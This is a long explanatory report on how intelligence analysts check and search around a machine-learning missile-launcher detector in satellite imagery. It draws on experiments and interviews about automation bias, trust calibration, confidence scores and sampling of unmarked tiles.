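People are worse at finding rare targets than common ones. Matzen and colleagues cite many studies of this effect, including a 2005 article in *Nature* by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two co-authors. A person who has looked at hundreds of empty images has good reason to expect the next one to be empty, and may stop searching it sooner. Better detectors make the problem worse because they leave fewer launchers among the unmarked tiles.

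The effect could also apply to marks. Only 15 per cent of the marks in the launcher example are right, whereas even the 50 per cent detector in the letter experiments put 44 per cent of its boxes on a T. An analyst who has just rejected 17 marks on cranes and pipe carriers may reject the launcher that comes next. The Sandia experiments did not test a detector with so many false alarms, so they are better evidence about people who trust marks too much than about people who are used to dismissing them.

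Doctors have a similar problem with software that marks possible tumours on breast X-rays. Correct marks help people find cancers, but people are very likely to overlook a cancer the software leaves unmarked, according to Matzen and colleagues' summary of the research. In an experiment by Kunar and Watson, warning people that relying on the marks might lead them to miss a cancer had little effect, but telling them not to use the marks improved their answers on the images the software got wrong.

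An agency could hide the detector's marks on some tiles, so that the analyst searches those tiles without knowing what the detector found there. If it told analysts to ignore every mark, it would gain nothing from the detector.

### Experts and novices

Another Sandia study replaced the letters with photographs of cooling towers, the wide-based concrete towers with a narrow waist found beside many power stations. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues describe it in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* as a test for nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The images also contained windmills, smokestacks and plumes of steam. The simulated detector was right on 80 per cent of the images. The researchers compared how a small number of Sandia's nuclear experts and a group of online workers did the task.

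Correct marks helped both experts and novices. When the detector was wrong, novices made more mistakes than they did without its help, while experts did about as well as they did unaided. Novices sometimes accepted a box around the wrong kind of tower, perhaps because they were unsure what the right kind looked like. In the letter search, anyone who looked inside the box could tell a T from an L. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, an earlier Sandia presentation (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021), shows the same difference between the two tasks. False alarms hurt performance on letters only when the detector was at its most accurate, but they hurt performance on cooling towers even with the 80 per cent detector.

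Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues report in *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* that novices relied on the detector most for the most difficult towers, and more than experts did. A real detector would also be most likely to fail on those images.

The study included so few experts that it could easily have missed a moderate effect on them. Expertise is also specific to particular types of object. An analyst who has studied the SS-20 for ten years may be close to a novice when a new launcher appears. Gastelum and colleagues make a similar point about inspectors who meet unfamiliar equipment. An agency should therefore have each mark checked by someone who knows that type of object, who may not be the most senior analyst.

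Training might help novices more than a warning does. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), intelligence analysts had to tell real images from AI-generated ones. They were right 72 per cent of the time before training, and about 9 percentage points more often after it (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 15 points). They also mistook fewer real images for AI-generated ones, so they had not just become more suspicious. However, they were judging whole images and had no detector's marks to check.

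### Tests with radar images

In an experiment reported in *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) showed radar images to 12 working Israeli Air Force imagery analysts. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some of them targets. In some blocks of images, red boxes marked possible targets, and the researchers told the analysts what share of the boxes was correct. In other blocks, the analysts saw mirror images of the same scenes without boxes.

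| Share of boxes that were right | Targets found with boxes | Targets found without | Other objects wrongly called targets, with boxes | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 58% | 27% | 18% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 23% | 24% |
| 33% | 52% | 66% | 21% | 26% |

Good boxes made the analysts more willing to call something a target, so they found more targets but also made more false alarms. Poor boxes had the opposite effect. Setter and colleagues found no significant change in how well the analysts could tell targets from other objects. The unaided results varied from 58 to 69 per cent between blocks, nearly as large a difference as the boxes seemed to make.

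In the bottom row, where two-thirds of the boxes were wrong, the analysts found fewer targets than they did without any boxes. They knew the boxes were unreliable and became more cautious, which led them to reject real targets too. This is the most worrying result for anyone using the launcher detector, which is wrong even more often, on 85 per cent of its marks. With only 12 analysts, the experiment can't establish how large the loss would be, but it does show that false alarms can make analysts miss real targets, besides taking a few seconds each to reject.

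*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports an older US experiment in which 12 volunteers at an Air Force base looked for an actual Scud missile launcher in radar images. None of them had worked with radar operationally. Every image also contained a communications van and a German truck chosen as a look-alike. The volunteers saw 180 images with four boxes from a real target-finding program and the same 180 without boxes.

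The volunteers located the launcher in 79 per cent of the images both with and without the boxes, but felt more confident with them. They were right 88 per cent of the time when the boxes covered all three vehicles, and 71 per cent of the time when all four boxes were false alarms. See and colleagues concluded that bad boxes were worse than none. That may be true, but they compared the 71 per cent with the unaided result for all the images. The program may have failed on images that were also harder for people, in which case the volunteers would have done worse on those images even without boxes.

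The volunteers located every launcher on open ground even when all the boxes were wrong, but only about half of those among scattered trees and bushes. False boxes may therefore do little harm when the real object is easy to see.

These results complicate Gastelum and colleagues' advice that developers choose a low threshold because people reject false alarms more easily than they find misses. They expect analysts to ask colleagues about doubtful marks, but also warn that too many false alarms could lead people to ignore the detector. Even three false alarms per image may be too many. In a 1986 experiment described by See and colleagues, people correctly designated 67 per cent of targets without help, 90 per cent with a program that raised one false alarm per image, and 67 per cent again when it raised three. An agency should test a lower threshold with its own analysts and count the launchers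 they report, since the detector may mark more launchers while analysts accept fewer. Another Sandia paper, *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (2022), found different results for letters and a nuclear task, and likewise recommends testing such aids where people will use them.

### How to check a mark

None of the published experiments described here tests a complete checking procedure, but their results suggest a sensible one. The analyst should start with the object in the box and look for the features in the labelling guide, such as a single long canister with five bands. Without checking those features, an analyst who sees a box labelled "launcher" can too easily agree that the object looks like one. If the features are visible and the object is familiar, the analyst can accept the mark. Otherwise the analyst needs something to compare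 the object with.

| Comparison | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier images of the same place | Whether the object is new or has stood there for years | Some launchers stay parked for months |
| An image from another sensor | Whether an object that looks right in a photograph also looks right on radar | The object may have moved between the images, and a good decoy may fool both sensors |
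| Pictures of known look-alikes | Whether a crane or pipe carrier fits just as well | The image may be too blurred to show the difference |
| Objects nearby | Whether the usual support vehicles are there | The detector may have relied on the same surroundings |

Comparing an image with earlier ones is often the easiest way to identify likely false alarms, because many come from things that don't move, such as pipes, roofs and storage tanks. Suppose that an image from the previous month already showed 400 of the 495 false alarms in the example and 10 of the 90 launchers. The marks on new objects would then be 80 launchers and 95 false alarms, so their precision would be 46 per cent instead of 15. The analyst should examine these first. The other marks still need a check, because rejecting them all would lose 10 launchers, but a faster check may be enough.

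It is better to measure look-alikes than to judge them by eye. The Scud launcher in See and colleagues' images was about 13.3 metres long and the German truck about 9 metres. At the radar's resolution of roughly 1.2 metres, the launcher spanned 11 pixels and the truck between 7 and 8. An analyst can measure that difference on a clear image, but it could disappear if bushes hid one end of the launcher or a trailer stood behind the truck.

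Analysts should be somewhat cautious about using nearby objects to check a mark. See and colleagues' volunteers did better when the boxes covered the support van as well as the launcher and the truck, and the instructions had told them to look for three bright spots close together. But if the detector marked an object because of the concrete pad under it, an analyst who accepts the mark because of the pad is only relying on the same evidence again. A good check uses evidence that the detector did not have.

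The analyst also needs to be able to answer "uncertain". If the software accepts only yes or no, the analyst will record doubtful launchers as certain or reject them, depending on mood and how many false alarms came before.

### When to ask a second person

Asking a second person about all 585 marks would double the work. A second opinion makes most sense when the first analyst is still unsure after the comparisons, when the object is new or unfamiliar, or when the answer may lead someone to do something they can't undo. A rejected mark can matter as much as an accepted one. If the question is whether any missile unit has left its base, wrongly rejecting the mark on the only launcher in a forest would change the answer.

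Like the people who label test images, the second analyst should preferably not see the detector's box or type label, and should look at the image before seeing the first analyst's answer. The second analyst needs to know roughly where to look, so the software could outline a larger area containing several objects and prompt the analyst to identify which, if any, is a launcher.

Two people can also search more thoroughly than one. Averaged over the three blocks without boxes, Setter and colleagues' analysts found 64 per cent of the targets and wrongly reported 22 per cent of the other objects. If two such analysts worked separately and made unrelated mistakes, they would find 87 per cent of the targets between them, because both would miss only 13 per cent (0.36 × 0.36). But between them they would also wrongly report 39 per cent of the other objects. Both figures would probably be lower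 in practice, because a launcher that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other, and a convincing look-alike may fool both. It would make sense to count an object as a possible launcher if either analyst reports it, and then have them discuss any disagreements.

Gastelum and colleagues rely on second opinions to remove false alarms, and note that misses are harder to correct this way. An analyst can ask a colleague about a doubtful mark, but nobody asks about a tile that looks empty, so an agency has to schedule searches of unmarked tiles in advance.

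### How to search the unmarked tiles

Searching all 9,415 unmarked tiles would remove most of the benefit of having a detector, but searching a random sample can show whether the detector is missing many launchers. If analysts search 2,400 tiles, or about 25.5 per cent, each of the 10 missed launchers has a 74.5 per cent chance of being outside the sample. The chance that all 10 are outside it is about 0.745 to the power of 10, or 5 per cent, so the sample has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one.

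This assumes that they notice every launcher they meet, which the experiments give little reason to expect. The general formula, for 10 launchers, is:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share of tiles searched × share of launchers noticed)¹⁰

| Share of launchers the searcher notices | Tiles to search for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 2,400 |
| 74%, as for Ts in the unaided letter search | about 3,300 |
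| 50% | about 4,900 |
| 30% | about 8,100 |
| 25% | more than there are |

Agencies can measure the share of launchers a searcher notices by mixing in tiles known to contain one. Suppose the sample includes 50 of the tiles in which analysts have already confirmed a mark, with the boxes hidden. If the searcher finds 40 of those launchers and 2 new ones, the share is about 80 per cent, and the 2,400 unmarked tiles probably contain 2.5 launchers. All 9,415 would then contain about 10. With only two new launchers, this is a very rough estimate. It may also be too low, because the detector found the 50 planted launchers, so they are probably easier to see than the ones it missed. The planted tiles also make launchers less rare, which may help keep the searcher looking for longer.

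If a searcher who overlooks nothing finds no launchers in a sample of 2,400 unmarked tiles, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 10 remain in all the unmarked tiles. Together with the 90 confirmed launchers, this would mean that the detector had found at least about 90 per cent of the launchers, though it may still have missed some.

The sample should consist of separate tiles drawn from the whole area, because a detector's misses may be close together. It is more convenient to pick a quarter of the satellite images and search each one completely, but if snow caused the detector to miss all 10 launchers at a single base, and that base fits in one image, this method gives only a 25 per cent chance of finding any of them.

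Analysts can find more launchers per tile by starting with the tiles the detector almost marked. In the example, the 1,493 tiles that score between 0.2 and 0.5 contain 8 of the 10 missed launchers, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain one or two. Analysts should search these tiles without boxes, because marking them would have the same effect as lowering the threshold and would again produce too many false alarms.

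The last 2 launchers are in the 7,922 tiles with the lowest scores, and analysts would have to search more than 6,000 of those at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The launchers may be under nets, or of a new type that the detector wasn't trained on. An expert who knows where a missile unit is likely to hide, such as in clearings beside forest roads near the base, has a better chance of finding them than a random search. But analysts can't use the results of an expert's search to estimate how many launchers remain elsewhere, so they still need to search some tiles at random. If either search turns up a missed launcher, analysts should work out what made it hard to detect, such as snow, netting or shadow, and then search all the other unmarked tiles with the same feature.

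## How analysts come to trust or distrust a detector

An agency can require analysts to check a detector's marks and to search a sample of unmarked tiles, but it can't dictate how carefully they look, which depends partly on how much they trust the detector. That trust comes from their own experience, from colleagues and from what appears on the screen beside each mark.

### Trust, compliance and reliance

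In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and a failure would hurt the person. Dorton and Harper, in *Trustable AI*, apply this definition to naval intelligence, where the agent may be a colleague or software. Analysts' behaviour can differ from their trust in a detector. An analyst with a deadline may accept a detector's marks without trusting it, and another may trust it but still check every mark because the rules require it.

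Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes compliance, which means acting on an alert, from reliance, which means doing nothing because there is no alert. An analyst complies with a detector by accepting a mark and relies on it by skipping an unmarked tile. Both can lead to mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses "error of commission" for acting on wrong guidance and "error of omission" for failing to act because the machine gave no alert.

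The launcher detector deserves much less compliance (accepting its marks) than reliance (skipping the tiles it leaves unmarked). Only 15 per cent of its marks are right, so it would be foolish to accept one unchecked. But 9,405 of the 9,415 unmarked tiles are empty, so an analyst who skips one has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing nothing. If a commander asks whether the detector has found every launcher in the area, the answer is no, because ten are in the unmarked tiles. An analyst asked "Do you trust the detector?" could therefore reasonably give different answers, depending on which of these uses they had in mind.

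False alarms mainly damage compliance, because people stop believing alerts that are usually wrong. Misses should also damage reliance, but only if people notice them. An analyst who opens 100 of the detector's marks a day sees about 85 false alarms. An analyst who searches 100 unmarked tiles a day, and overlooks nothing, finds a missed launcher about once every nine days. Ordinary use therefore gives analysts many reasons to doubt the marks and very few to doubt the unmarked tiles. Errors also become harder to notice as a detector becomes more accurate.

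The two behaviours are not completely separate. False alarms may also make people less willing to rely on the absence of a mark, and the Sandia letter searches gave weak evidence of this.

### What intelligence professionals describe

The most direct evidence from the profession comes from Dorton and Harper's *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022). Using the critical incident technique, they asked intelligence professionals to recall an occasion when they gained or lost trust in an AI tool, and collected 30 incidents from 29 people. They then checked each account against a list of possible factors. The most prominent factors were how well people could understand the tool and how well it performed, and most incidents involved at least two factors.

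Dorton and Harper's earlier article gives more detail on nine of the accounts, all from naval intelligence.

| Factor in the account | Four accounts of gaining trust | Five accounts of losing trust |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the tool did and why | 3 | 5 |
| Usefulness for the job | 3 | 3 |
| Endorsement by other people | 2 | 0 |
| Errors or false alarms | 0 | 3 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 |

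Analysts who understood a tool could tolerate its mistakes because they knew why it had made them. One signals intelligence collector learned that a tool was good at flagging signals worth a look but poor at identifying them, and used it only for flagging. This is close to calibrated trust, and it developed without the tool improving. Search and rescue planners who lost trust in a mapping product could not find its errors because they did not understand the theory behind it.

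Other people also affected trust. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, re-examined the 30 incidents and found 27 instances in which someone else's dealings with the tool had changed the participant's trust. Seventeen of these came before the participant had used it. Ten concerned whether users or experts had helped to develop the tool, and seven concerned how other people had prepared its data. One participant lost trust after learning that the analysts labelling the training data were not allowed to say how confident they were or to answer "I don't know". Labellers need an "uncertain" option to keep the data clean, and this case suggests that leaving it out also reduces the developers' credibility with users.

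Seven more instances came while people were using the tool. In four of these, people who weren't using the tool had confirmed or disputed its output, for example when another intelligence unit confirmed that a threat was in the area. In two, participants lost trust because their colleagues had come to depend on the tool and could no longer recognise its errors. Dorton admits that some of the 27 may not concern trust in the tool. An analyst who hears that the labels were poor has learned something about how well the detector is likely to perform, and has good reason to trust it less.

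Vogel, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of AI on intelligence analysis*, place more weight on the workplace, treating collaboration, accountability and management as problems alongside the algorithm's transparency. Workplace problems can affect a detector even if the software works well. For example, if managers can see how often each analyst overrules the detector, an analyst may accept doubtful marks to avoid looking slow or difficult. The agency would then record high compliance from someone who doesn't trust the detector. Vogel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis*, argues that agencies should consider such human factors before they design a tool.

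Anna Knack and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute consulted people involved in intelligence work for *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022). According to UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, they found that explanations of machine learning tended to focus on its mathematics. They recommended different explanations for data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies, and wanted analysts to help test both the models and the screens that display them. Knack said the difficulty was presenting "the right amount of technical information" about a model's performance. An analyst using a launcher detector probably needs to know how often marks similar to the one being checked are right, which conditions cause misses and what the engineers never tested, rather than how many layers the network has.

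The institute later studied the people who receive analysts' conclusions. For *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) held interviews and focus groups with 30 people from British government and intelligence. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented classifier output during a fictional threat to an election. The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes. They were also more willing to trust a finding when a non-AI source supported it. Both tendencies suit detectors, which identify objects and produce marks that people can compare with other reports. But the exercise tested what officials said and decided in a scenario when they knew researchers were watching.

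In *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*, Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2022) asked six British and American analysts about CISpaces, a prototype that helps analysts lay out evidence and competing explanations as a diagram but is not a detector. The analysts watched a ten-minute video of it and answered 35 multiple-choice and 17 open questions. Most of their answers were favourable, including those on whether they would use it. One analyst warned that "time is the one thing that analysts don't have" and that building the diagrams would take ten times as long.

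Toniolo and colleagues conclude that CISpaces may improve analysts' performance, but the six experienced people in this evaluation saw a demonstration and did not use the tool to analyse anything. Their answers are good evidence of what they liked and disliked in the demonstration. The statistical model produced some odd results, such as a negative link between expecting better output and finding the tool useful, which the researchers attribute to the small sample.

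### What interviews can't show

These studies show which reasons analysts give for trusting a tool, and they reveal problems that a laboratory experiment might miss, such as the labellers who could not say "I don't know". They can't show how common those problems are. Dorton and Harper asked about defining events, so uneventful months with a reliable tool would not have come up. Their accounts also cover many kinds of AI, and for most of them there is no independent record of whether the tool was accurate. An analyst may have lost trust in a good tool after one memorable error.

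*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) shows that people can think a system's accuracy has changed when it has not. In the first experiment, 107 online workers reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which a simulated detector had put boxes around human faces. The detector was right on 80 per cent of the images in every round, but the workers thought it less accurate in the third round than in the first. In two further experiments, on software that sorted textbook passages by subject, people thought the software had become more accurate, but its accuracy had not changed.

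Some of the workers in the first experiment only said whether the detector had got each image right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. Those who corrected the boxes were more likely to think that the detector had got worse. Honeycutt and colleagues write in their summary that making corrections also lowered trust, as it had in an earlier version of the experiment. However, they found no significant difference in stated trust in this larger version. They suspect that people remember errors better after spending time correcting them. If so, analysts who correct boxes for retraining may think worse of a detector that hasn't changed.

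Much of the evidence comes from interviews, partly because controlled experiments with analysts are hard to run. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, notes that few military people are free to take part, so there may be too little data for a statistically significant result. Dstl found experiments less helpful than it had hoped and recommends also letting users talk about how a system is working, even if they misjudge their own performance. This is a reasonable way to find faults in a tool, but to decide whether analysts should trust it more or less, an agency still has to compare what they say with a record of how often the tool was right.

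### Two explanations for analysts' reluctance

Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, attributes much of analysts' reluctance to use detectors to their professional pride in reading images themselves and to accountability rules written for human reasoning. Under those rules, agencies expect a chain of reasoning that a neural network can't provide. If this explanation is right, even a good detector would go unused until the rules and the culture changed. The other explanation is that analysts are being careful, because they answer personally for conclusions that may lead to an attack and nobody has shown them how well the detector works on their images.

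The interviews offer some support for Pierson's explanation. Trust often rose or fell for reasons other than the tool's results. One of Dorton and Harper's participants trusted a tool "a bit before even using it" because trusted teammates already did. When Toniolo and colleagues asked what makes an analysis robust, one analyst mentioned the analyst's experience and another an audit trail of how someone had reached the conclusion, neither of which is provided by a detection with a score of 0.9. A commentary in Just Security, an online journal on national security law and policy, spells out the official expectation, arguing that intelligence agencies must be able to explain how they reach conclusions, including the part played by AI.

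Rejecting a machine's correct output can also be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Kahn and colleagues attribute the rejection to extreme stress, so the case is little evidence of whether professional pride makes people distrust machines.

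One of Dorton and Harper's participants described an incident that is better evidence that caution can be reasonable. During training off the coast of Virginia, a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier reported a dangerous aircraft that the ship's software had identified. The officer in charge of the ship's defence nearly called the crew to battle stations before realising that the aircraft could not be there. Nobody had told the sailor that the software classified every unidentified contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and the whole section, and they needed nearly half the deployment to win it back. Analysts who hear such a story learn that people are blamed for believing a machine's false alarm.

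The test record gives analysts further reason to be careful. The Air Force program that was right a quarter of the time reported 90 per cent confidence, and NGA has not published results showing where its own detectors fail. Still, analysts don't seem hostile to software as such. The six analysts in Toniolo and colleagues' study were interested in a rough prototype, although people who agree to evaluate a prototype are probably more open to new tools than their colleagues are.

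If identity is the main obstacle, analysts should stay reluctant even after a detector has worked well on their own images, but if caution is, they should start to use it. Two cases fit the caution explanation. The special operations troops in Somalia disconnected an early version of Maven but later found that its marks sometimes helped, and the signals collector kept an imperfect tool for the one job it did well. These are only two cases, but no comparable case in the public record shows analysts rejecting a detector that had performed well in front of them, so caution looks like the better explanation for now.

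Pierson is still right that the rules matter. If an agency wants analysts to skip unmarked tiles, it has to decide who is responsible when one of those tiles contains a launcher. As long as analysts are responsible, it is rational for them to keep searching the unmarked tiles.

### Experiments on what to show beside a mark

Developers often try to earn trust by showing more information with each mark, such as a confidence score or an explanation. This information is worth showing if people then accept more correct marks and reject more wrong ones, but it may do harm if they only report more trust.

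Jones, Trumbo and colleagues describe another of Sandia's visual search experiments in *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making* (2021). They compared confidence scores that matched the simulated detector's accuracy with scores that were generally too high, generally too low or random, and with no scores. Random scores probably made people's answers worse. The other scores probably helped people stay accurate as the task went on, but those that matched the detector's accuracy helped no more than those that were too high or too low.

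This seems to contradict the advice to calibrate confidence scores. But if every score is too high by a similar amount, people can probably still see which marks deserve the most doubt, whereas random scores lead them to check the wrong ones. A good ranking is enough for an analyst who only has to decide which marks to examine first, but the number itself has to be right when the analyst must tell a commander how likely it is that an object is a launcher. The experiment measured accuracy and speed in a search task, so it doesn't show that calibration is unnecessary for reports.

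Medical software provides evidence on how people react to low confidence scores. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low AI confidence led clinicians working on breast cancer to trust the software less, agree with it less often and take longer over a diagnosis. They were clearly using the scores, but this would help patients only if the software gave low scores to the cases it got wrong. Similarly, a detector that gave low scores to real launchers in snow would make analysts doubt marks they should accept.

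The way software marks an object may matter as much as the score. Ronald Kneusel and Michael Mozer, in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2017), compared ordinary boxes with graded highlighting, which makes a region stand out more or less according to the classifier's confidence. People searched better with the graded version in experiments on artificial and natural images, so it improved their decisions and not just their stated trust. A likely reason is that a box either appears or doesn't, so a tile that just missed the threshold looks the same as one with no sign of a launcher. With graded highlighting, a tile that scored 0.45 would look slightly different from one that scored 0.01.

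Graded highlighting could help with misses, since 8 of the 10 launchers without a box in the example have scores between 0.2 and 0.5. It could also bring back too many false alarms, because nearly 1,500 tiles fall in that range. A launcher with a very low score would be even less conspicuous than before. An agency would have to test graded highlighting on images where targets are as rare as in its real searches.

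Interviewed analysts most often want explanations, but the evidence that explanations improve decisions is weaker. For a detector, an explanation might be a coloured overlay showing which pixels most affected the score, or a few training pictures that resemble the object. An overlay could show that the detector was responding to the concrete pad and not the vehicle, which would be a good reason to reject the mark. But if the overlay highlighted the long body of a crane that the detector had marked as a launcher, an analyst might find it convincing, because launchers have long bodies too.

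Honeycutt and colleagues cite studies in which explanations increased users' trust in a system and helped them understand it, and others in which explanations that meant little to users led them to underestimate its accuracy. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review, write that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. They add that the designs that best counter automation bias encourage users to verify the output themselves. By that standard, a picture of a known look-alike beside the detector's mark may be more useful than an explanation of how the network reached its score, because the analyst can check the marked object against the picture.

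Better design also can't easily extend explanations to missed objects, because a missed launcher has no mark to explain. Explanations can therefore improve compliance while leaving reliance unchanged. They can even increase reliance if analysts impressed by the explained marks conclude that the detector must be thorough.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether a tool has helped them. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, people who classify documents received suggestions from a machine learning tool. Correct suggestions improved their accuracy and wrong ones reduced it. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong suggestion than when they correctly rejected one. An agency that judged the tool by its users' confidence would have counted some of the errors it caused as successes.

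### What users hear about testing

Analysts also form expectations about a detector from what others tell them, before they see any of its marks. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested this with 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

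Cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did. In the easier trials where the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing" as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public.

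Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust among cadets, possibly because of their training. The lower rate of following wrong advice supports that reading, although the groups differed in other ways and did the task three years apart. The cadets' response to the description is more ambiguous, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random regardless of the description, so the claim of extensive testing did not indicate whether the advice was right. Cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but a vendor's exaggerated claim would probably have influenced them too.

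Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the trials, but this figure is probably much too high. The comparison contains about as many trials as it would if it included every easy trial with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, people who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it were counted as rejecting its advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have kept their answers because they were confident in them. The experiment could not test errors of omission, because nobody had a chance to notice something on which the AI had given no advice.

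### What an agency can do

A record of how the detector has performed on their own images is the most useful thing an agency can give analysts. According to Dstl, analysts already learn about a system by comparing its answers with other sources. But each analyst sees only a small part of its output, and Honeycutt and colleagues' experiments suggest that people's running impressions drift. A shared record would let a new analyst start with the whole team's experience.

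Suppose a team has checked 200 of the launcher detector's marks and sorted them by ground cover.

| Ground cover | Marks checked | Right | Share right | Likely long-run range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare ground | 120 | 30 | 25% | 18 to 33% |
| Snow | 80 | 4 | 5% | 2 to 12% |
| All | 200 | 34 | 17% | 12 to 23% |

An analyst who knew only the overall figure would be too sceptical of marks on bare ground and not sceptical enough of marks in snow. Without the 95 per cent confidence intervals, a new analyst might read too much into a handful of cases. The table does not show how far analysts can rely on the detector when it leaves a tile unmarked. For that, the team needs a separate count of how many unmarked tiles people have searched under each condition and how many launchers they found there. This count should appear beside the first table, because otherwise analysts will tend to judge the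 whole detector by its marks.

Analysts also need practice on images whose contents are known, including some in which the detector missed an object. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes an experiment in which 130 people each searched 100 sites for a human figure. They had four drone images of each site and an imperfect detector to help them, and they did a tracking task at the same time. After each site, they learned the true answer and whether they and the detector had been right, then rated their trust in the detector. An agency could have new analysts do the same with launchers, and an instructor could check whether their trust fell in the conditions where the detector was weak.

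Practice can mislead analysts if the detector makes errors much more often in it than in real work. An analyst who saw a missed launcher in every fifth practice tile might later search far too slowly, or decide that the detector was worthless. But practice at the real error rate would include hardly any misses. A sensible compromise is to include many errors in the practice set, so that analysts learn what they look like, and to tell analysts how common these errors are in normal use.

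Even short training can have some effect. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, 32 intelligence analysts became better at telling real images from AI-generated ones after a 30-minute session. An expert showed them 57 images, pointed out typical flaws and warned them not to depend on any single clue. Earlier research had found that written checklists without examples or feedback produced no significant improvement, so a memo listing a detector's weaknesses would probably do little. The analysts had no detector to check, and they took the second test straight after the session, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasted.

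Commanders and officials need some training too, because they can disregard an analyst's caution and treat every box the detector draws as a fact. Hughes and colleagues recommend basic briefings on AI for decision-makers, and optional expert briefings just before important decisions that rely on AI. They also suggest keeping the main report readable for non-specialists and supplying technical details on request.

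Finally, analysts need to learn whether they were right to accept or reject a mark. This is easier for objects than for large judgements, such as what a foreign government intended, which are often impossible to confirm. A sharper image may arrive the next day, or another unit may identify the vehicle from its radio signals. Someone then has to send that result back to the analyst who made the decision. Analysts also need a way to reach the developers. One of Dorton's participants lost trust in a tool partly because there was no obvious way to report problems, and could only complain to colleagues in the same branch.

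Analysts are likely to get one-sided feedback unless the agency plans for it. When an analyst accepts a mark, other people look at the object and may discover that it's a crane, but usually nobody looks again at a rejected mark, so if the analyst mistook a launcher for a crane, the mistake goes undiscovered. Analysts would hear about the false alarms they accepted but not the real launchers they rejected, and would gradually learn to reject too many marks. The agency can correct this by also following up a random sample of rejected marks.

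Confirmation of a detector's output has to be independent. An analyst in Toniolo and colleagues' evaluation warned that a single piece of information can reach an analyst through several reports and look like several pieces. If a second unit reports a launcher because it saw the same detector's box, its report gives the first analyst no new reason to trust the detector.

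## Dividing the work between analysts and machines

An agency can divide the work between analysts and a detector in several ways. Analysts can check the detector's marks, search without the detector, or search first and then run the detector over the same images. They can also search without seeing the marks and compare results at the end. Or the agency can send the detector's output straight to users. The choice affects how many launchers the agency finds and how long the search takes, even if the analysts and the detector get no better.

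The table shows the conditions that suit each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Time available | How common the object is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People search alone | High | High | Enough to search the whole area | Too new or rare to train a detector |
| Detector marks, people check | Moderate | High | Little | Rare, but with enough pictures to train and test a detector |
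| People search first, detector second | High | Moderate | Enough for a full search and some checking | Rare |
| Both search independently | High | High | More than for any other arrangement | Rare |
| Detector's output goes out unreviewed | Low | Low | Seconds, or too many images for people to look at | Common |

When analysts check the places a detector has marked, their hours depend on the number of marks, not the size of the area, so this is the obvious way to search a whole country. Analysts can reject the false alarms, but they rarely find launchers the detector missed.

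If analysts search before they see the detector's boxes, the boxes can't influence their search. The software then shows them only the boxes it drew in places they passed over. In an independent search, a second analyst also checks every disagreement, including objects that only the first analyst reported. This is worth the extra time when a false report would do as much harm as a miss.

Using a detector's output without review makes sense when a single error matters little. For example, if a detector automatically points another camera at a suspected launcher, a false alarm wastes only one picture.

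### Three arrangements on the same 10,000 tiles

Suppose, as before, that the detector marks 90 of the 100 launchers and 495 empty tiles. Suppose also that an analyst spends 30 seconds on each tile and judges every mark correctly. Without help, the analyst finds 74 per cent of the launchers, the same share as people found in Sandia's unaided letter search.

| Arrangement | Tiles to look at | Hours | Launchers found |
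|---|---|---|---|
| People search alone | 10,000 | 83 | 74 |
| People check the marks | 585 | 5 | 90 |
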